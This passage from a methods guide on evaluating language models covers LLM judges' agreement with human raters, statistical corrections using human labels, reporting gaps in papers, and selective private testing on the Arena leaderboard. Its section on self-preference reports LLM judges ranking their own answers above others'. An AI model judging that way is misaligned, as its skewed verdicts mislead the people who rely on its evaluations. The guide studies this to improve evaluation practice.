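These results depended heavily on the setup. When the researchers replaced Arena Hard with an older set of prompts, AlpacaEval, the correlation for another judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, fell from 0.84 to 0.49. On AlpacaEval, the correlation for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.90 when it picked a winner and 0.50 when it used a five-point preference scale. A change to the model, prompts, answer format or scoring method therefore calls for a new check of the judge.

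High correlations also come partly from pairs of models that are easy to rank. Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs with similar Chatbot Arena ratings, excluding pairs that human votes couldn't separate. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval, tau fell by about 0.25 for models within roughly 40 rating points of each other, so about one more pair in eight was in the wrong order. A 40-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 56%, and many papers claim improvements of that size.

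The automatic judges that best predicted individual human choices weren't always the best at ranking systems. Gao and colleagues scored the judges on both tasks using the same human judgments from one dataset, and the two sets of scores put the judges in substantially different orders. Judges have improved since this study, but a small bias will always matter more when the systems are close in quality.

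### When raters themselves disagree

An LLM judge's apparent accuracy depends on which items are in the validation set. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), professional scriptwriters wrote dialogues, and models wrote alternative versions of single turns. Five people compared each alternative with the writer's own turn for content and style, and said whether it was a reasonable continuation. The table shows how often an LLM judge matched the most common human answer.

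| Raters who gave the most common answer | Judge with a five-point scale | Judge with a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 34% | 76% |
| Three or four of five | 38% | 80% |
| All five | 63% | 93% |

All five raters agreed on only about a quarter of items. If researchers validate a judge only on unanimous items, they will overstate its accuracy on the rest. They should draw the validation items at random from the evaluation and report the judge's accuracy separately for unanimous and divided items.

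Subasic and colleagues also trained programs to combine several metrics into one score. The program that did best on their own data reached a correlation of 0.63 with people's content scores there, but only 0.23 on a second collection of conversations. A simpler linear combination reached 0.59 on their own data and 0.50 on the second collection. These results show that a metric fitted to one set of human judgments needs to be tested on another. Because the raters were judging similarity to a reference, the correlations don't show how well the scores would predict preference.

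### Judges that favor their own answers

Errors are especially likely to be one-sided when a model judges its own responses. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models from 2026 answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. Both ranks were for the same text, so a model that wrote better answers would not look biased just for ranking them highly.

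All eight judges favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the authors' names slightly reduced the bias, which suggests that judges were responding to familiar style or reasoning rather than to the names. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference.

Counting how often a judge picks its own answers would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the judges as a group also ranked it first. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answers in only 18.8% of pairs, yet ranked them higher than the other judges did.

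This study uses other LLMs as its reference point. The physicians' review was unfinished, so nobody yet knows which rankings experts would support. All eight judges may also share a bias, such as a bias toward long answers. Using judges from other developers and checking whether leaving out any one judge changes the result are still sensible precautions.

### GDPval's experts and automated grader

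OpenAI tested a judge on much longer work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For the 220 tasks they published, experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from models and a professional. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

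Blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from file names but did not change the style or content, so experts may have recognized some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes named itself.

Each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. With three samples per task and three experts per sample, testing one model takes 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of expert time if each is done separately. The researchers therefore built an automated grader from GPT-5. Its judgments matched the experts' 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

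That 5-point difference is larger than it looks. The measure gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%. The automated grader scored 15.7 points above 50% and the experts scored 20.8 points above it, so the grader's margin was about a quarter smaller. The average also excludes 12 tasks that the grader couldn't handle reliably, for example because they required internet access.

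Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, and lower for OpenAI's more capable models. So the grader was least reliable on some of the models OpenAI would most want to test. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that self-preference may explain the lower agreement. They still recommend expert comparison and treat the grader as a cheaper but incomplete substitute.

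### Correcting a judge with human labels

Researchers often collect a few hundred human labels, report how often the automatic judge agreed with them, and then base the result on the judge alone. It is better to use the labels to correct the judge's win rate.

Suppose an automatic judge compares two models on 2,000 prompts, and people label a random 200 of them. The judge gives the new model a win rate of 60% on all 2,000 prompts and 62% on the 200. People give it 55% on the 200. The judge therefore overestimates the new model's win rate by about 7 points, and the simplest correction is to subtract 7 points from the 60%, which gives 53%.

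A more precise version is

estimate = h + b × (J − j)

where h is the human win rate on the 200 prompts, j is the judge's win rate on the same prompts, J is the judge's win rate on all 2,000, and b is the slope from a regression of the human labels on the judge's. The simple correction sets b to 1. If the slope is 0.6, the estimate is 55 + 0.6 × (60 − 62) = 53.8%.

The variance of this estimate is the variance from human labels alone, multiplied by

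1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels, n is the number of human labels, and N is the number of judge labels, including those on the prompts that people labeled. With 200 human labels, 2,000 judge labels and a correlation of 0.6, the factor is 1 − 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.676. The combined estimate is as precise as 200 / 0.676, or about 296, human labels. The margin of error falls from about 6.9 points to 5.7.

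That is a modest gain for 2,000 judge labels. The judge labels alone would give an estimate of around 60% with a margin of about 2 points, but that estimate appears too high based on the human labels. More judge labels would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the true value.

The gain depends mostly on how well the judge predicts individual human choices. The table applies to win rates near 50%, where a correlation of 0.6 means 80% agreement.

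| Agreement with people | Correlation | Worth of 200 human labels with 2,000 judge labels | With unlimited judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 234 | 238 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 296 | 313 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 472 | 556 |

The slope b matters most for weak judges. At a correlation of 0.4, the simple correction with b = 1 would be less precise than ignoring the judge, and 200 human labels would give only as much precision as about 169 used alone. The human-labeled pairs also have to be a random sample. If people label only the pairs on which the judge seemed unsure, the correction will estimate the judge's errors from hard pairs and apply that estimate to easy ones.

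### Choosing both sample sizes

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this into a planning method. The researcher first works out how many labels a human-only study would need, n*, then looks for combinations of human and judge labels that give the same precision. Rearranging the variance formula gives the number of human labels:

n = N × (1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

In Kim's example, the target n* is 200 human labels and ρ² is 0.70. With 2,000 judge labels, 65 human labels are enough. Adding more judge labels can't reduce the number of human labels needed below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

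A ρ² of 0.70 is optimistic for preference judgments, since it corresponds to about 92% agreement. Detecting a 56% win rate takes 731 human judgments without judge labels. Adding ten times as many judge labels reduces that number to about 485 if the correlation is 0.6, or about 624 if it is 0.4.

If the judge is less reliable on some kinds of prompt, people should label more of those. Kim considers two groups of 500 prompts, with a ρ² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match the precision of 200 human labels, people would have to label at least 94 prompts, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Sampling both groups equally would take about 101. The reduction is small unless the judge is very good on one group and very poor on the other. Analysts who sample unequally also have to weight the labels to correct for it.

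After the correction, a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, at least in reasonably large samples, because the researchers decide which prompts people label and so know each prompt's chance of selection. The main risk in planning is that a small pilot overestimates the correlation, which leaves the final study with too few human labels. Kim recommends planning with a conservative value for the correlation. The method treats human labels as the standard, so it can't correct the raters' own biases, such as a preference for confident but wrong answers.

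### When a judge can stand in for raters

For a single comparison, validating a judge well enough to replace raters can cost more than asking the raters. If the judge agrees with people 70% of the time, measuring the gap between its win rate and theirs to within 3 points takes about 1,280 human labels. Measuring the human win rate directly to the same precision takes about 1,070. Validation saves money only if the gap stays similar in later comparisons. In DPO's human study, the gap ranged from 4 to 16 points with the same prompt.

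An automatic judge can replace human raters when the difference between systems is much larger than any plausible gap between the judge's results and the raters', for example when a developer wants to discard clearly worse versions of a model. Researchers should validate the judge on similar models and the same kind of prompts, and report the result as a judge's preference.

If the claim is about what people prefer and the difference is modest, an automatic judge should supplement human evaluation rather than replace it. Human labels on a random subsample then determine where the estimate lies, and the judge makes it somewhat more precise. Researchers should also report the human-only result so that readers can see how much the judge changed the estimate.

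An automatic judge shouldn't replace human raters if its scores were used as the training reward or to select the version of the model being tested. It also shouldn't decide a close comparison that includes a model from its own developer, or replace specialists on tasks where nobody has compared its verdicts with theirs. When raters are divided, a single verdict from a judge also doesn't show how many people would have preferred the other response.

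## What papers report and what they should report

Readers can judge a human evaluation only by what the paper reports about it, and most papers report little. The best evidence comes from a study that Mei and colleagues presented in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. They began with 9,172 papers published from 2023 to 2025 at ACL and four related conferences. They used a keyword search and then a majority vote of three language models to narrow these to 1,891 papers in which people judged long, free-form generated text. Five people read a sample of 356 from 2024 and 2025, discarded 72 that did not fit, and coded the other 284 by hand against 20 criteria.

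A paper met a criterion if it gave any information at all on the point.

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Anything about the raters' background | 71% |
| A reason for judging those qualities | 52% |
| Instructions to raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Where the researchers recruited raters | 35% |
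| How they resolved disagreements | 30% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Rating interface or its code | 28% |
| Earlier work that supports the choice of qualities | 26% |
| Steps to ensure careful rating | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Number of items behind the agreement figure | 17% |
| Rules for who could take part | 14% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9.6% |
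| Filtering of bad data | 6% |
| Power analysis to set the sample size | 0% |

The median and most common score was 7 out of 20. Five papers scored above 13. Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to reach 15 or 16 rather than the full 20, because some criteria don't always apply. For example, a study whose raters settle every disagreement by discussion may have no agreement rate to report.

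The score weights all criteria equally, so a screenshot of the interface counts as much as a confidence interval. It also gives the same credit for good and bad practice. Some papers earned credit for quality control by keeping only the items on which all raters agreed, which hides disagreement that readers need to know about.

The missing statistics are probably the most serious gap, because the studies were small. Among papers that gave the numbers, the medians were three raters and 170 items. If one rater compares two responses on each of 170 prompts, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points, and the study has a 90% chance of detecting a preference only if the true win rate is at least about 62%. Having three people judge every prompt lowers that threshold to about 60%. Only 22% of the papers used pairwise comparisons, so this example doesn't describe the typical study. Readers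 can do this calculation themselves if a paper omits it, unless the paper is among the 15% that don't say how many items raters judged.

### What the 20 criteria leave out

None of the full codebook's 37 questions covers whether the raters had also supplied training data. The closest question is whether the paper's authors served as raters, and 13% of the papers that described their raters reported that they had. The codebook also has no question about blinding, response order or the choice of baseline. A paper could therefore meet all 20 criteria even if the people who trained a model judged it against a weak baseline and could see the names of both. Many of the sampled papers probably did not train on human preferences, which would explain the missing question about training data. But without that question, nobody knows how often papers disclose whether their raters were independent.

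Because the coding was lenient, actual reporting is probably worse than the table suggests. However, the coders recorded only the first human evaluation in each paper, so they would miss details given for a later one, which would make reporting look worse than it is. The sample also excludes machine translation, code, journals and the reports that companies publish with their models.

The coding was only moderately reliable. On five test papers, the three assistants matched the lead authors' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The study, though careful, also contains reporting errors. In the model paragraph it offers other authors, the agreement is 73% and the kappa is 0.54. An appendix also lists standard errors of about 0.1 percentage points, apparently because someone divided by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples. With 284 papers, the true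 standard errors are up to 3 points, as the caption of the main chart correctly implies. Generating such numbers directly from the analysis code would prevent the mismatched agreement figures but not the miscalculated standard errors.

### Is human evaluation disappearing?

Mei and colleagues report that the share of long-text papers with a human evaluation is falling. Adding up their counts by year gives more detail.

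| Year | Papers on long text | With human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 (61%) |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 (66%) |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 (43%) |

The whole decline came in 2025, when the number of papers on long text more than doubled. The number with human evaluation still rose by half, and its share of all papers stayed near 20%. So researchers still use human raters, but not in much of the new work. Language models sorted the papers for these counts and wrongly included a good many.

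The evidence that researchers increasingly use people to check LLM judges is weaker. The share of papers in which people and an LLM judge assessed the same qualities was 4% at the EMNLP conference in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Mei and colleagues call this a rise, but although the 2025 share is higher than the 2023 share, it is less than half the 2024 share. A language model coded the papers for these figures and matched human coders on this question only 76% of the time, so errors could account for much of the change. Among the hand-coded papers, those that used people to check an LLM judge did not report their human evaluations noticeably better than the rest.

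### Preference learning outside language models

Researchers also use human preferences to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. A person watches two short clips of the program's behavior and picks the better one. Often a second program replaces the person and picks whichever clip has the higher true score. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) surveyed 45 papers on this kind of training from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models, to see how many had used real people.

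In Muslimani and Taylor's list, 22 of the 45 entries are studies with participants other than the authors. One paper appears twice with opposite answers, so the correct count is 21 or 22 out of 44. Eighteen studies gave the number of participants, which ranged from 4 to 143 with a median of 19. Of the studies with outside participants, 41% included non-experts, and Muslimani and Taylor judged that none described participants' backgrounds in enough detail. They found the papers by keyword search and by following citations, so the sample may not be representative.

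The survey doesn't distinguish people who trained a system from people who judged the result. Participants in this field often do the training, as in Muslimani and Taylor's own experiment. Sixteen participants compared two-second clips of a program trying to balance a pole, and the researchers then measured success with the simulator's built-in score. That is a reasonable test when the goal is a balanced pole, and it shows that people can teach the system, but nobody judged whether they preferred the finished product. The survey's finding that half of the papers used outside participants therefore doesn't show that half ran a preference evaluation.

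Papers that make claims about groups should report the group sizes alongside them. In the same experiment, Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences by gender, age or education, and took this as a sign that the method works for people of diverse backgrounds. But only 12 people took part in the larger of the two tasks. On one measure of learning in that task, systems trained by men scored 35% higher on average than those trained by women (p = 0.085). That gap could be due to chance, but it is not good evidence that the groups are equal.

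### Datasheets, checklists and failed repetitions

Missing details have already prevented researchers from repeating earlier work. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws*, looked for published human evaluations that several laboratories could repeat together. Only 13% of the papers they considered had low enough barriers to repetition and enough obtainable information. They then found that all but one of the experiments they had selected had flaws serious enough to make them doubt that repeating it would be meaningful. They had to change their plan, and decided to standardize each experiment before running the new version twice.

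Missing information, unresponsive authors and experimental flaws need different remedies. More complete papers would solve the first problem and make the second matter less, since nobody has to write to an author whose appendix contains the instructions. Better reporting doesn't fix a flawed experiment, but it lets readers notice the flaw before they rely on the result.

The Human Evaluation Datasheet, now in its third version (Belz and Thomson, 2025), is a standard form for recording one experiment. It covers the systems, the sample of outputs, the raters, the procedure, ethics, and the definition of each quality that raters judged. Filling it in before collecting judgments is more useful than afterward, because a question that is hard to answer may reveal a decision that nobody has made.

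Conference checklists are shorter and compulsory. On the one used at ACL and its sister conferences, authors must state whether they included the full instructions, how they recruited and paid raters, and whether an ethics board approved the work. But only 52% of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample included instructions, 29% reported pay and 11% reported ethics review. Checklists evidently do little without verification, and Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill them in themselves and reviewers rarely audit them. ACL published the completed checklist for Mei and colleagues' paper beside the paper, so readers can at least compare the two.

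### How Arena works now

A paper can describe its evaluation perfectly and still mislead readers if its authors ran several evaluations and published only the one with the best results. The best-documented dispute over this practice concerns Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena.

Visitors to Arena still vote between responses from two unnamed models. After each vote, the site reveals the names and picks new models for the next response, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking. The Bradley–Terry formula includes terms for response style, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

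Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records changes in method in more detail than most papers do. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons, and in May it began counting the votes from them. It had found that these voters favored the response on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena disclosed both biases and added a term to the formula to correct for each.

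Arena has also changed how it ranks models whose confidence intervals overlap. These models used to share a rank, but each model now has a unique rank, listed with the range of ranks that the intervals allow. The range is more informative, though the single rank is easier to put in a headline.

Some of Arena's newer rankings don't rely on votes alone. One for AI agents, introduced in June 2026, uses signals such as retries and file downloads. The site's *Product Changelog* describes another, introduced in July, which uses reward models trained on past votes to rank models. "First on Arena" is therefore a preference result only if it refers to a ranking based on votes.

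For many commercial models, the vote-based score is a prominent public measure of preference. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon joined the text leaderboard in September 2026. Their changelog entries give a name and a setting such as "high" or "max", but not how many other versions the developer tried.

### Private testing and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) focused on how many versions of a model developers test on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before publishing a score. It found that developers could enter several unreleased versions under code names, see the scores privately, and publish only the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, it identified 27 private models from Meta (which was about to release Llama 4), 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, whose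 models compete on the leaderboard.

Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates quality because every score contains some luck. Suppose a developer tests ten versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and voting adds a random error with the same standard deviation. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 22 points. Half of that gain comes from finding a better version, and the other half is luck that would disappear if new visitors voted on the same model.

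The paper reports two different results for its simulation, which makes it hard to interpret. Testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points in the summary, but testing 20 raises it by only about 50 in the main text. If scores are normally distributed, these gains imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. The size of the gain therefore depends mostly on the assumed variation among versions.

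The researchers also ran two tests on the real site. They entered the same model twice, without telling Arena, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. They then entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so the first gap is about what chance would produce. That is consistent with the paper's argument, since a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from chance. The second gap probably includes a real difference between the versions.

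### Arena's reply and later rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread and that the two scores for the identical models had overlapping intervals. It puts the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Eleven points is a plausible estimate of the gain from luck alone. If 50 equally good models each received 3,000 votes against similar opponents, the best score would be about 14 points too high on average. A lead of that size means a win rate of only about 52%, which few users would notice, but it can move a model past several close competitors.

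The operators also denied that the policy was secret or favored large companies. They had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and said any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. But they promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

A related problem arose in April 2025, when the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard turned out to differ from the one Meta released. People had voted on a model that the public could not download. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version was customized "to optimize for human preference".

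Arena's current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address some of these complaints:

- A developer that offers early public access on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model.
- Once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score.
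- If Arena tested a model anonymously before its release, the score carries a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive. Arena introduced this label in September 2025. It covers more models than the original proposal, which applied only when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once. But the proposal required 2,000 new votes, and the rules now give no number.

Under the April 30, 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can still test several unreleased versions of a model and receive the results privately. Arena doesn't publish the scores of versions that are never released. New votes remove the part of a score that was due to luck, so the label deals with the statistical problem fairly well. But the votes don't show how many attempts a developer needed or how closely it fitted the model to the tastes of Arena's visitors.

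Arena also shares conversations from these private tests with developers to help them improve their models. Visitors' conversations can therefore become training data for models that visitors later judge. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that raising the share of Arena data in a training mixture from 0% to 70% increased a model's win rate on the Arena Hard prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators replied, correctly, that this test uses an LLM judge and only 500 prompts. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do well on Arena's kind of prompt, but not how much human voters would notice the difference.

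Arena sells evaluations to model developers, among others. Its annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). This is a good reason to make the number of private tests public, though it is not evidence that the scores are biased.

Selection of this kind is even harder to see in a research paper, because outsiders can't count the attempts. Suppose a team compares ten versions of its model with a baseline, using 300 judgments for each, and all ten are as good as the baseline. The highest-scoring version will win about 54.4% of its comparisons on average. The team should test the chosen version again on new comparisons and count only that result as its win rate, as it should when choosing a prompt for an LLM judge.

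### What to report, in order of importance

The items below are ordered by how badly a reader could misunderstand the win rate if a paper omits them. Pay and ethics review come late only because they affect the interpretation less, though they matter a great deal to the raters.

1. Which two systems the raters compared, with versions and dates, and how much work went into the baseline.
2. Whether any rater had supplied training data for either system, and whether the raters shared a vendor or instructions with people who had.
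3. How many versions and evaluations came before this one, and whether the reported judgments are new.
4. Where the prompts came from, who selected them, and how the researchers kept them out of the training data.
5. The numbers of wins, ties and losses, with a confidence interval that allows for repeated prompts and raters.
6. The numbers of prompts, raters and judgments per prompt, and the largest share of judgments made by one person.
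7. The exact question and answer options, with the full instructions and any differences from those used in training.
8. What raters could see and do, including whether they knew the systems' names, how the researchers set the order of responses, and whether raters could look things up.
9. How the researchers chose the sample size, and whether they looked at the results before they finished collecting.
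10. Which raters or judgments they excluded, under what rule, and what the win rate would be with those judgments included.
11. Raw agreement between raters, a suitable coefficient, and the number of items behind both.
12. Whether the win rate holds for responses of similar length, and whether anyone checked the facts.
13. How the researchers recruited and paid raters, who the raters were, and whether an ethics board reviewed the study.
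14. Where to find the prompts, responses and individual judgments, with anonymous codes for the raters.

If space is short, the first six items belong in the main text and the rest can go in an appendix. An abstract that gives a win rate should at least name the baseline.

### A model paragraph and a poor one

This paragraph describes an invented study of a model that gives gardening advice.

> We compared Fern 2 with Fern 1, the model our customers use now, on 1,200 requests that customers sent after we had finished training both. We recruited 80 fluent English speakers through Prolific, and each judged responses to 15 requests, with one rater per request. None had supplied training data or seen our training instructions. They saw two unlabeled responses in random order and chose the one that would help the sender more, or called them equal. We had already picked Fern 2 from four candidates,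 using different requests and raters. We needed about 1,100 requests to detect a 56% win rate with 90% power, allowing for ties and for correlation within raters. We did not look at the results early. Raters preferred Fern 2 in 588 comparisons and Fern 1 in 432, and called 180 equal. Counting ties as half, Fern 2's win rate is 56.5% (95% interval 53.6% to 59.4%, resampling raters). We replaced two raters who failed an attention check; adding their 30 judgments gives 56.3%. On a random 200 requests, a second rater gave the same answer as the first 64% of the time (Krippendorff's α = 0.42). Fern 2's responses were typically 12% longer, and on 410 pairs of similar length its win rate was 54% (49% to 59%). We did not check the advice for accuracy. Raters earned £13 an hour. The appendix contains the instructions, screenshots and anonymous judgments.

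The paragraph is about 230 words long. It includes two facts that weaken its claim and that interested readers could test next: greater length may explain part of the lead, and nobody knows whether the advice is right.

The same study could also appear like this:

> We also ran a human evaluation on real user requests. Annotators significantly preferred our model, choosing it in 58% of cases, which confirms that it is better aligned with human preferences and gives more helpful advice.

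The 58% is accurate, since 588 of the 1,020 judgments that weren't ties were wins. But readers don't know that the authors dropped ties, so they can't tell that raters saw no difference in 15% of cases. They also can't work out the margin of error without the number of judgments. With 1,020 judgments, the interval would be about 55% to 61%, and with 100 it would be 48% to 68%. Readers can use the word "significantly" to rule out the wider interval, which includes 50%, only if the authors used a suitable test, and they don't name the test.

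Readers also can't tell what the model was compared with. The baseline might be the previous version, a competitor's best model or a model nobody has used for years. The annotators might be customers, strangers, the people who trained the model or the authors themselves, and they might have known which model wrote each response. The 58% might also be the best of four results. Finally, the raters only read the gardening advice and nobody tested it, so the result doesn't show that following the "more helpful advice" would improve a garden.
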